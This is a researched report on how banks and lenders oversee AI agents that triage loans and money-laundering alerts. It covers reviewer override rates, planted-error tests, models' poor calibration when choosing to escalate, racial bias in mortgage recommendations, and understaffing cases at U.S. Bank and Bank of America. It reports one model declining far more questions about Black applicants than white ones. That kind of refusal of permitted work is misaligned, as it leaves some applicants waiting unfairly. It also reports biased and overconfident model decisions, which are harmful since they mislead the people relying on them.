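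Explaining the score seemed to help in that experiment, and with one method accuracy rose to 59%. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) then tested the same analysts under conditions closer to their real job. The shop's software automatically approves payments with a risk score under 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts review mainly the payments in between. The new sample had the real fraud rate of 15%, and analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The study also measured lost revenue instead of the number of correct decisions, because a mistake on a $2,000 payment costs more than one on a $20 payment.

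Under these conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods improved decisions. To find out whether explanations help its reviewers, a bank should therefore test them with real staff, real case proportions and realistic costs. Surveys of analysts aren't enough, because people's opinions of an explanation don't reliably predict how well they decide with it.

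### Why a low override rate proves little

Banks can easily count overrides, but the override rate doesn't measure the share of an agent's mistakes that reviewers catch. For example, two lenders' agents might each propose 4,000 refusals a year, and the underwriters at each lender might override 80 of them, or 2%, all correctly. If the first agent was wrong 100 times and the second 800 times, the first lender would still wrongly refuse 20 people and the second 720.

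In general, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and w the share of correct recommendations that they override by mistake. The override rate is then

r = e × s + (1 − e) × w.

The override rate alone isn't enough to work out how often the agent is wrong, how often reviewers catch its mistakes, and how often they override correct decisions. An override rate of 2% could mean a good agent with attentive reviewers, a bad agent with inattentive ones, or reviewers who override mainly when the agent is right.

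The measure is even less informative for money-laundering alerts, because most of them are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are suspicious and an agent proposes to close 960, including 10 suspicious ones. A perfect reviewer would override 10 of the 960, or about 1%. A reviewer who approved every closure without reading the alert would override none and still be right about 99% of the time.

A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if e × s is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the agent's error rate, s is the share of its mistakes that reviewers correct, and w is the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly override. A more accurate agent leaves reviewers fewer mistakes to correct and more correct recommendations to spoil. If an agent is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers correct 40% of its mistakes, they add more mistakes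 than they remove once they wrongly override more than about 1.7% of its correct recommendations.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A bank can measure s directly by planting cases whose recommendation is known to be wrong among its reviewers' ordinary work. To test AML staff, it could take an old alert that led to a suspicious activity report, change the names and dates, and attach an agent's summary that recommends closing it. Ordinary code has to keep the planted case out of the live systems so that no decision on it affects a customer. To measure w, the bank also needs cases whose recommendation is known to be right.

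These two numbers make the override rate useful. Suppose a lender finds that its underwriters catch 40% of planted errors and wrongly override 0.5% of correct recommendations. If they override 2% of 4,000 real refusals, then

e = (r − w) / (s − w) = (0.02 − 0.005) / (0.4 − 0.005),

or about 3.8%. The agent was therefore wrong about 152 times. The underwriters corrected about 61 of these mistakes and missed 91, and the other 19 of their 80 overrides were wrong.

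The test needs enough planted cases. If a team catches 60 of 100, its true catch rate probably lies between about 50% and 70%. If one reviewer catches 12 of 20, hers could be from about 40% to 80%, a range too wide for judging her work.

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants used AI recommendations to decide on referrals for eye patients. The AI was wrong about one of the five patients in each condition. Participants agreed with the wrong recommendation 77% of the time when they saw no explanation, and 92% of the time when the screen showed which facts had influenced the AI most. Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly with and without explanations.

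Planted errors give a misleading result if they are easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but only 30% of the agent's own, the bank will think its review works much better than it does and will underestimate the agent's error rate. The best errors to plant are therefore ones the agent actually made and a blind re-review later found. Even these can't test whether reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody at the bank has recognised yet.

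Reviewers may also resent being tested in secret. A bank can tell them that some cases are planted without saying which, and this may make them read more carefully. Planted cases take time away from real ones, so 5 a week per reviewer may be reasonable but 50 would not be.

Some researchers want such tests to be compulsory. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article, reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also cites successes, including UK child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Because results differ this much, each bank has reason to test its own reviewers instead of assuming that they resemble those in a published experiment.

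### What helps reviewers

The clearest advantage a reviewer can have is information that the machine lacks. An underwriter who only rereads the agent's summary doesn't have that advantage. Costello's lenders had talked to their customers, while Green and Chen's participants had only the model's inputs. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) presents research on a lender in Zhejiang, China. People made all of the lender's decisions until 2020, AI made them all from 2021, and loan officers have made them with an AI's help since mid-2023. According to *Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides on that research, the officers' written comments mention business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations for lawsuits or cash-flow problems.

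Reviewers also do better when they decide before seeing the recommendation. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, this order raised the score from 0.802 to 0.813, closing about half of the remaining gap to the model's score. It also reduced racial bias in the experiment on defendants. When participants were simply shown the prediction, a high-risk prediction influenced their estimates much more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.38 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the model and 1 means adopting its answer, and it fell to 0.07 when participants made their own estimate first.

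Part of the improvement was in participants' own first estimates, which were better than those of people who never saw the model, probably because participants had learned from its predictions on earlier cases. The method takes longer because the reviewer must work through the file before getting any help. A bank could require it for a random tenth of cases, or for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

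Immediate feedback made Green and Chen's participants worse at estimating the risk of default. After learning that one borrower had repaid and another hadn't, many began to answer 0% or 100%, as though every outcome had been certain. But a single default doesn't show that an estimate of 20% was wrong. Lenders should therefore give underwriters results for large groups of similar loans, or for planted cases with a clear answer.

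An explanation helps when the reviewer can check it with little effort. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, the agent could say that an applicant's income fell in March and link to the payslip, which an underwriter can read in seconds. She can't check a statement that the applicant's "overall profile indicates elevated risk" without redoing the assessment. Fluent text can also make advice seem more credible than it is, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on how language models give advice.

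That paper also summarises research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had too much to attend to. None of the three credit experiments varied the workload, so they can't show how many files an underwriter can review properly in a day. The score made the fraud analysts both faster and less accurate, which suggests that managers shouldn't treat faster review as a gain in itself.

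Finally, review depends on whether the bank makes disagreement easy. Costello's lenders departed further from the model once they could do so with a slider. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment with loan officers, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. The officers decided more accurately and fairly after being encouraged to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

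Rewarding every override would be a mistake, though, as the Joint Research Centre's participants show. It would be better to judge reviewers on planted cases and credit them both for catching wrong recommendations and for accepting correct ones. Incentives outside the review matter too. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the amount lent has a reason to overrule refusals and accept approvals, whatever the file contains.

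### What the results imply for the three positions

The experiments offer little support for the idea that having a person approve every consequential decision protects customers from a machine's mistakes. Adding a person can make decisions less accurate and, as the Joint Research Centre found, can add the reviewer's own bias. Other reasons for requiring human approval, such as having someone answerable for each decision, don't depend on how many mistakes people catch. The evidence favours letting reviewers contact the customer and asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the agent's.

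Supporters of having people review only exceptions can cite *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. The algorithm and the people performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, so a lender would lose little accuracy by automating those.

The same experiment complicates this position, because people did much worse on risky and complex loans, which are the ones a lender would usually escalate. The fraud analysts also struggled with payments near the threshold. A case that is hard for a model may be just as hard for a person with the same file. The experiment compared two separate underwriting processes, so it doesn't show how underwriters would do with an agent's help and more time. But it suggests that a bank should escalate a case when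 a person can find out something new, for example by calling an employer, and not merely because the model is unsure. If nobody can learn more, a smaller loan or a refusal may be better than a review.

These studies most strongly support testing outcomes. Researchers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see the discrimination only by comparing thousands of choices, and Costello and colleagues needed payment records to find out where discretion helped and where it hurt. A bank could run similar comparisons on its own lending by giving a random half of its underwriters more freedom to depart from the agent.

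The position is weaker for money-laundering alerts because it relies on investigators, and no one has tested how well they spot a language model's mistakes. A bank that adopts outcome testing has to test the investigators first.

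## Can an agent recognise the cases it should hand over?

Reviewers can correct only the cases that reach them, so if people review only the exceptions, the system needs a way to find them. The simplest way is to let the agent decide when it needs help. This works if the agent escalates the cases it would have got wrong and handles the rest alone.

### When language models act and when they escalate

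*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models from four families on predicting human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether the online lender LendingClub had approved a loan application, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. All the cases came from records of real decisions, so each prediction could be checked.

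Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, it also received a statistic about similar cases that indicated how often a prediction for such a case would be right, for example that LendingClub had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

If a wrong action costs R times as much as a review and the reviewer is always right, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. When a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. For an alert that costs $50 to review and $5,000 if missed, R is 100 and the threshold is 99%.

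DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases when given no instructions about costs. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. It was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for a much larger Qwen model. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, which means they would escalate more than half of their cases even if every prediction were right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. A bank that switches to a cheaper version of its model could therefore send far more or far fewer cases to its reviewers, even with the same prompt.

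The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers estimated how accurate each model considered itself by removing the accuracy statistic and counting how often it escalated. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without the statistic, and also 30% when the statistic put its accuracy at 85%, they took its self-estimate to be 85%. The self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%).

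A model can estimate its own accuracy well on average and still be far off on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment. A lender using this model would pay underwriters to review applications that the model predicted well.

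Overconfidence is more dangerous because it lets mistakes through. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a model whose estimates are too high by some amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by the same amount. In the alert example, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by 3 points would close alerts that it has only a 96% chance of judging correctly. On each one, the bank saves a $50 review but accepts an expected loss of 4% × $5,000, or $200. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a theoretical study of agents that can escalate in the middle of a task, Shaikh (2026) similarly concludes that better calibration reduces costs more than smarter routing of cases does, and that confident mistakes limit the whole approach.

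### Teaching a model to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to improve the models' choices. They told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, let them reason longer before answering, or did both. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
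| The statistic and the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The statistic and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| The statistic, the costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. With more reasoning and no costs, it predicted better but escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases.

Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong. The model was given the accuracy figure and only had to compare it with 75%, which ordinary code could do perfectly.

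The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B (trained it further) on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the statistic, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in 100% of cases in nearly every test, including the film task, which they had left out of the training.

Without the statistic, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. Training had taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, so it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. Even 84% overstates the model's ability to decide when to escalate, because many of the test questions had extreme cost ratios. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and escalating is right for almost any plausible accuracy.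 At a cost ratio of 4, where the answer depends on the actual accuracy, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The loan task is also limited because it counted a prediction as correct if it matched LendingClub's decision, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If LendingClub had wrongly refused someone, a model that spotted the mistake would be marked wrong. The results therefore show how well models recognise when they will agree with past decisions, rather than how well they recognise bad loans.

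### Confidence in newer models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment with models released later in 2026. Several studies have tested whether newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but none used loans or money-laundering alerts.

Models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% for nearly all its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time and stated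 43%.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions, showed that newer models aren't always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on it and consistently understated its confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), however, found that the latest models' answers fit their stated confidence better than those of older models. This fit is a weaker property than calibration, because an answer can fit the stated confidence and still be wrong.

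A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it ranks cases correctly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it did solve. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that, across many prediction tasks, models' risk scores were poorly calibrated but often separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones, mainly on tasks the models already did well. A bank could use such scores to decide which cases to review first, but not to estimate an error rate.

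Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence scores in the question-answering test were between 90% and 100%, so they would be of little use even for ranking its answers. A bank that escalated every answer with a score below 90% would have reviewed almost none, and more than one in six of the answers it accepted would have been wrong.

### Checking the evidence instead of the confidence

An agent can also decide what to escalate by checking whether the evidence supports a decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tests this approach on money-laundering alerts. Its system works in four steps:

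1. It retrieves the customer's details, the relevant transactions, the bank's policies and similar past cases.
2. A language model recommends closing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the alert to a full investigation. It must cite a retrieved item for each claim and list contradicting or missing evidence separately.
3. A checking program rejects citations that don't exist and amounts or dates that don't match the records, and the model tries again.
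4. The system changes or removes an important fact and runs the model again. If the recommendation relied on that fact, it should change.

The main data set contains 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million synthetic transactions, generated by a statistical model fitted to the confidential records of the Danish bank Spar Nord. The researchers also used a simulator with known laundering schemes. They trained their models on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested them on the latest 20%, since a bank would also have to use past alerts to judge later ones. The table converts the published rates into counts per 100 suspicious alerts.

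| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Innocent alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | about 355 |
| Predictive model using totals for each alert | 66 | about 91 |
| Predictive model using the network of transfers | 71 | about 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | about 134 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | about 76 |
| The same, with changed facts as a test | 75 | about 67 |

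The full system would save investigators a lot of work compared with fixed rules, but it failed to escalate one in four suspicious alerts, slightly more than the rules missed. The language model alone did worse than both predictive models, and 38% of its citations were to evidence that didn't exist, compared with 2% for the full system.

These results come from synthetic alerts and unnamed language models. Each recommendation includes a confidence score, but the study reports no test of whether those scores were calibrated. To save money, the study also suggests giving each alert a quick score first and running the full system only on the riskiest or most ambiguous ones. An alert wrongly scored as safe would then never reach the checks that might have caught the error.

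An insurance study tests more directly whether an agent notices that it lacks information it needs. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, created 635 synthetic applications for small-business insurance and a 143-page book of underwriting rules. The system had to accept each application, reject it or refer it to a person. In one fifth of the applications, a decisive fact was missing and no other source contained it. For example, a grocery qualified only if its shop floor was smaller than 5,000 square feet, but the file didn't give the floor area.

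With GPT-5.2, a single prompt handled 56.7% of these 127 applications correctly. Giving the model the relevant pages of the rule book didn't help, with 53.5% handled correctly. A system of three agents using the same model reached 84.3%. One agent worked out what was missing and looked for it in outside data, and if it found nothing, the application went to a person. The improvement came from making the search for missing facts a separate step.

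The agents still mishandled about 20 of the 127 applications. They also did slightly worse than the single prompt, at 81.9% against 84.3%, on applications that openly broke one rule. Ordinary code could enforce many of those rules once the facts were in the right fields. A lender could divide the work on a loan the same way, with an agent that looks for a missing payslip and code that stops the application if the agent doesn't find one.

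### Why confidence doesn't reveal discrimination

An agent can make an unfair decision even when the file is complete. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and at what interest rate.

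The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when an otherwise identical application described the applicant as Black instead of white. It also recommended interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. In a wider test of eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all recommended higher rates for Black applicants, but not all recommended fewer approvals.

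A lender wouldn't normally tell an agent the applicant's race, but a name can suggest it. When Bowen and colleagues used names that most people associate with Black or white Americans, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points for approvals and 0.10 points for interest rates.

Bowen and colleagues didn't measure the model's confidence, but a confidence score would be a poor way to find this bias. A lender might escalate every application with an estimated default probability between 8% and 15%, refuse those above that range and approve those below it. Two applicants have identical finances and a true default probability of 12%. The model estimates the white applicant's risk correctly, so an underwriter reads his file. It overestimates the Black applicant's risk by 4 percentage points, so she is automatically refused at 16%. The bias makes her case look like a clearer refusal, so it never reaches an underwriter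 who might have noticed the error.

A perfectly calibrated model can also discriminate. If it learned from underwriters who refused good applicants from one group, its decisions made with 95% confidence will match theirs 95% of the time, including the unfair refusals.

Escalation rates can differ by race. Claude 3 Opus, one of the eight models, answered nearly every question about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, often declining on the grounds that race was a factor. If a lender treated each refusal as an escalation, Black applicants would have to wait for a human reviewer far more often.

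These models date from 2024, and later ones may behave better. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Google's open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, which signalled race. It approved about 27% of each group, with no significant difference in how strongly it favoured approval or refusal. But its internal calculations distinguished between the groups, and the difference grew through most of the model's layers. Equal confidence therefore doesn't prove that a model has ignored race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that the size of the gap in interest rates, and which group it favoured, varied with the model and the prompt, so a lender can't rely on a test of somebody else's system.

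The prompt can also reduce the gap. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the difference in approvals disappeared and the difference in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. They detected both changes by comparing matched applications.

### Why confidence fails against criminals who imitate ordinary customers

A biased model treats some honest people as risky. A launderer tries to achieve the opposite and make a risky account look ordinary.

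A calibrated score describes an average over past cases. Say a bank has had 10,000 alerts that its model gave a 0.5% chance of being suspicious, and 50 of them were, as predicted. Launderers then find out what these alerts have in common and arrange their own transfers to match. If they add 100 alerts, 150 out of 10,100 are suspicious, or about 1.5%. The model still gives each one 0.5%, because the new alerts have the same features as the old ones. With an escalation threshold of 1%, the agent closes them all.

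Forged evidence makes the problem worse. If a customer who received $60,000 uploads a false contract for a house sale, the document explains the money and makes the agent more confident. Checking the agent's citations won't expose the forgery, since the cited document exists and the amount matches. A test for unfamiliar cases will miss it too, because house sales are common.

A launderer has less control over records that someone else keeps. The agent can look up the house sale in the land registry, and ordinary code can prevent it from closing the alert if the registry shows no sale. But the registry will also confirm a real sale in which the buyer was an accomplice who overpaid. Imitating an ordinary customer is also harder across many accounts than in one. In the study of synthetic alerts, the predictive model that used the network of transfers caught 71 of every 100 suspicious alerts,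 compared with 66 for the model that used only totals for each alert.

### A separate model to correct the agent's confidence

A bank can use a separate model, rather than the agent's own confidence, to estimate how likely each decision is to be right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this. The bank collects cases with known answers that it hasn't used for training, and compares the agent's stated confidence with its accuracy on them. If the agent was right in 82% of the cases where it stated 98%, the correction changes 98% to 82%. The bank then sets the highest error rate it will accept and looks for a threshold that keeps errors within that limit.

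In an invented test with 1,000 past cases, an agent that decides alone when its corrected confidence is at least 80% would decide 800 cases and get 32 (4%) wrong. With a threshold of 90%, it would decide 600 and get 10 (1.7%) wrong. A bank that accepts an error rate of up to 3% would have to choose the higher threshold, where the true error rate, allowing for chance, is unlikely to be above about 2.8%.

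This corrects an agent that is regularly too confident or too cautious, but it can't separate good answers from bad ones if the agent gives nearly all of them the same confidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The correction would lower the confidence from 98% to 82% for every case, so the bank would have to escalate all of them or none. A predictive model that uses case facts such as income, debts and the pattern of transfers may be better at separating good answers from bad ones. Both predictive models in the study of synthetic alerts did better than the language model alone.

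The separate model also has to be trained on correct answers, but for refused loans and closed alerts a bank usually has only its staff's opinions. If those opinions are biased, the corrected score will reproduce the bias. The score will also go out of date if launderers change their methods, and stay that way until someone notices.

### Categories that always go to a person

Mandatory categories apply regardless of the agent's confidence, so an agent that is 99.9% confident in a wrong answer still can't close an alert that belongs to one. They are the best protection where the bank can say in advance that a mistake would be especially harmful. They also work for cases with missing evidence if the bank lists the facts each decision requires.

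Escalation categories don't help when the agent fills in a field wrongly because it misread a document, as the Erste Bank prototype misread a list of covenants. A bank also can't write a category for a problem nobody has thought of.

A mandatory category can also burden one group of customers. If a lender sends every application with foreign payslips to an underwriter, recent immigrants will wait longer for a decision. The underwriter may correct some unfair refusals, but the lender should measure the delay as well as the results.

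### Random review of confident decisions

Random review can find unexpected kinds of mistakes. To look for confident mistakes, the bank should draw a separate sample from the decisions with the highest confidence. Otherwise it may mostly check doubtful cases, where it already expects errors. If investigators find that 3% of decisions made at 99% confidence or more were wrong, the bank knows that the confidence scores are too high and can correct them or add a category of cases that must go to a human reviewer.

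But random review corrects only the mistakes in the sample, and it fails when the investigator is as easily deceived as the agent. She may accept the forged contract too, unless she has time to call the land registry or the other bank.

A lender can test its own agent for discrimination by repeating Bowen and colleagues' experiment, rerunning past applications with different names and comparing the results. This takes almost none of the reviewers' time. In the experiment with names, approvals differed by about 13 applications in every 1,000, too few for an underwriter to notice when reading files one at a time.

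## What happens when cases arrive faster than people can review them

Mandatory review categories and random checks catch some mistakes that an agent makes with high confidence, but they also give reviewers more cases to read. If a bank adds checks without adding staff, a backlog forms. Unless the bank hires more reviewers, customers may wait longer for loans and payments, or money may leave the country before anyone reads the alert.

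### A backlog that grows by 500 cases a month

Suppose a bank's monitoring system raises 10,000 alerts a month, and an agent closes 8,000 and escalates 2,000. The bank has ten analysts, each with 150 hours a month for reviews. If each case takes an hour, they can review 1,500 cases, leaving 500 unreviewed.

If a cases arrive each month and the analysts can clear c, the backlog after t months is (a − c) × t. A new case at the back of the queue then waits

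(a − c) × t / c

months. In the example, the wait grows by about ten days every month. After three months the backlog is 1,500 cases and the wait is one month. After a year the backlog is 6,000 cases and the wait is four months.

Four more analysts would raise capacity to 2,100 cases a month and stop the backlog from growing. But they would leave room for only 100 extra cases a month, so a backlog of 1,500 would take 15 months to clear. With six more analysts, it would take less than four months. A bank that normally keeps up also needs spare capacity. If 1,450 cases arrive in an ordinary month and a new monitoring rule produces a one-time surge of 600 more, the original ten analysts, who can review 1,500 a month, need a year to catch up.

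The analysts could instead cut each review to 45 minutes and clear all 2,000. Suppose 100 of these cases are suspicious and analysts recognise 90% of the suspicious cases they review for an hour. With hour-long reviews, the team finds about 68 a month, and 25 are still in the queue. With 45-minute reviews, it finds more only if analysts still recognise at least 68% of suspicious cases. If they recognise 60%, they find 60 and close the other 40, which nobody will look at again. At one bank that FinCEN penalised, analysts each reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day, according to Compliance Services Group, which leaves less than five minutes per alert.

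The team could also review the riskiest cases first instead of the oldest. This makes sense when it can't review them all, but the 500 least risky cases each month would never be reviewed. This would effectively raise the bank's escalation threshold without anyone deciding to.

If a person had to decide every alert, the bank would need about 67 analysts. At $50 a review, that would cost $500,000 a month, compared with $100,000 for reviewing only the 2,000 cases the agent escalates.

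### When the legal clocks start

A month's wait has different legal consequences for an alert and for a loan application.

A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), or 60 if there is no known suspect. That period normally starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the alert is raised. With a one-month backlog, a bank could therefore file 60 days after the alert and still be on time. With a four-month backlog, filing could take five months, and the customer could keep moving money throughout.

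A bank can't rely on this for long, because FFIEC expects it to review alerts within a reasonable time. FinCEN penalised Bank of America for late reports on activity its investigators had not reviewed. At Shinhan Bank America, chronic understaffing contributed to a large backlog of alerts and to late reports, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*.

A lender can tolerate less delay, because its 30 days under Regulation B start when it receives a completed application. An application is complete when the lender has the information it normally uses, such as the credit report and payslips, so days spent waiting for an underwriter count toward the 30. A lender with the same backlog as the bank would begin to miss the deadline after about three months.

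A lender could meet the 30-day deadline by refusing everyone still waiting on the 29th day. But it would have to give each applicant the real reasons for the refusal, and a shortage of underwriters has nothing to do with whether an applicant can repay.

### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts to fit its staff

U.S. Bank avoided a visible backlog by limiting the number of alerts its software could raise. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes limits on two parts of the software. One part scored unusual transactions and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, and cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009 even though the bank was growing. An account with a high score could go unnoticed if enough other accounts scored higher. The other part ran 22 fixed rules, and the bank capped alerts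 from the six that usually raised the most.

The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. For much of the period it had between 25 and 30, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). An employee wrote that the number of alerts they worked on depended increasingly on "staffing levels" alone. In December 2009 the bank's AML officer warned that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". The OCC had also told the bank several times not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff.

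The bank had been testing alerts just below the caps since 2007, so it knew it was missing suspicious activity. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions they tested had led to a SAR. The Justice Department gives a range of 30% to 80%. Most ordinary alerts are false alarms, so these rates were a strong sign that the caps were far too low. Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

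Besides the caps, the bank used a 90-day rule to keep alert numbers down. Once an account had triggered an alert, the fixed rules couldn't generate another for it for 90 days, even if the first had led to a SAR. In a 2013 review of just three of the fixed rules, the bank found that this had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth pursuing. In June 2013, wire transfers triggered alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some of whom may have been counted twice, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

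A consultant later estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs if it had kept its monthly limit on scored alerts at 1,000 from April 2006 to December 2008 instead of cutting it to 500. The higher limit would have added at most 16,500 reviews, so at least 3.4% of the extra reviews would have led to a report. At the hypothetical price of $50 a review, each extra report would have cost at most about $1,500.

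After an order from the OCC in 2015, the bank re-examined several six-month periods. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late SARs on transactions worth about $719 million. About one alert in 11 led to a SAR, a much lower share than in the bank's own tests, perhaps because the tests had sampled alerts just below the caps. The re-examination also covered other faults, including money transfers that the bank had never monitored, and FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs to suppressed alerts.

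FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million. The bank owed $70 million of that to the Treasury, and other payments counted towards the rest. The Justice Department also asked a court to make the bank meet FinCEN every year for two years and explain why its staffing was sufficient. Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, received a separate $450,000 penalty for failing to prevent the violations.

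### TD Bank and Bank of America

TD Bank kept many transactions out of the queue by not monitoring them. When it pleaded guilty in October 2024, US prosecutors said it had not automatically monitored about 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. They linked this to a policy of holding budgets flat. FinCEN's penalty was $1.3 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*. The whole settlement was about $3 billion, according to Business Standard's *US govt hits BofA with $1.2 billion fine over money laundering violations*.

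Similar gaps have occurred since. Troutman, a law firm, describes a $125 million penalty against a US broker-dealer that failed to monitor more than 50,000 foreign currency wires worth over $10 billion. FinCEN had already identified faults in the broker-dealer's monitoring in 2018. Hiring more analysts would not have been enough at either firm, because a person can't review a transaction that never enters the monitoring system.

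Bank of America's case was closer to U.S. Bank's. It ended in October 2026 with a $1.2 billion penalty from FinCEN, and the OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards that total. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admitted that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act from at least January 2018 to July 2025. In this law, "willfully" includes reckless disregard.

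Bank of America's monitoring system, Event Processor, gave each alert points and grouped the alerts by customer. It opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). Bank staff had chosen that threshold by judgement. In the bank's own tests, 38% to 45% of the groups just below the threshold would have led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), partly because some serious risk factors counted for only one point. In 2023 the bank's head of financial crimes had a manager repeat an unfavourable test, and the conclusion of the second test was that the system was "working as intended".

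Bank of America lowered the threshold in December 2023. It then found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 reports on activity worth almost $4 billion. Merrill Lynch, its brokerage arm, had relied on the same system and paid a $7.5 million SEC fine in June 2026. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) reports that internal analyses had shown the problem by April 2020.

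Bank of America expected the lower threshold to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026), which cites FinCEN. Each added employee would handle about 21 investigations a month, spending about seven hours on each if they had 150 hours a month for this work. At that rate, the bank in the backlog example would need 93 analysts for its 2,000 escalated cases instead of 14.

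*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that about 200,000 alerts at Bank of America had no investigator assigned in 2024. The timing suggests that lowering the threshold exposed a hidden shortage of staff. The OCC also found that staff lacked skills and training, and that the bank had known for years that suspicious activity wasn't reaching investigators, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026).

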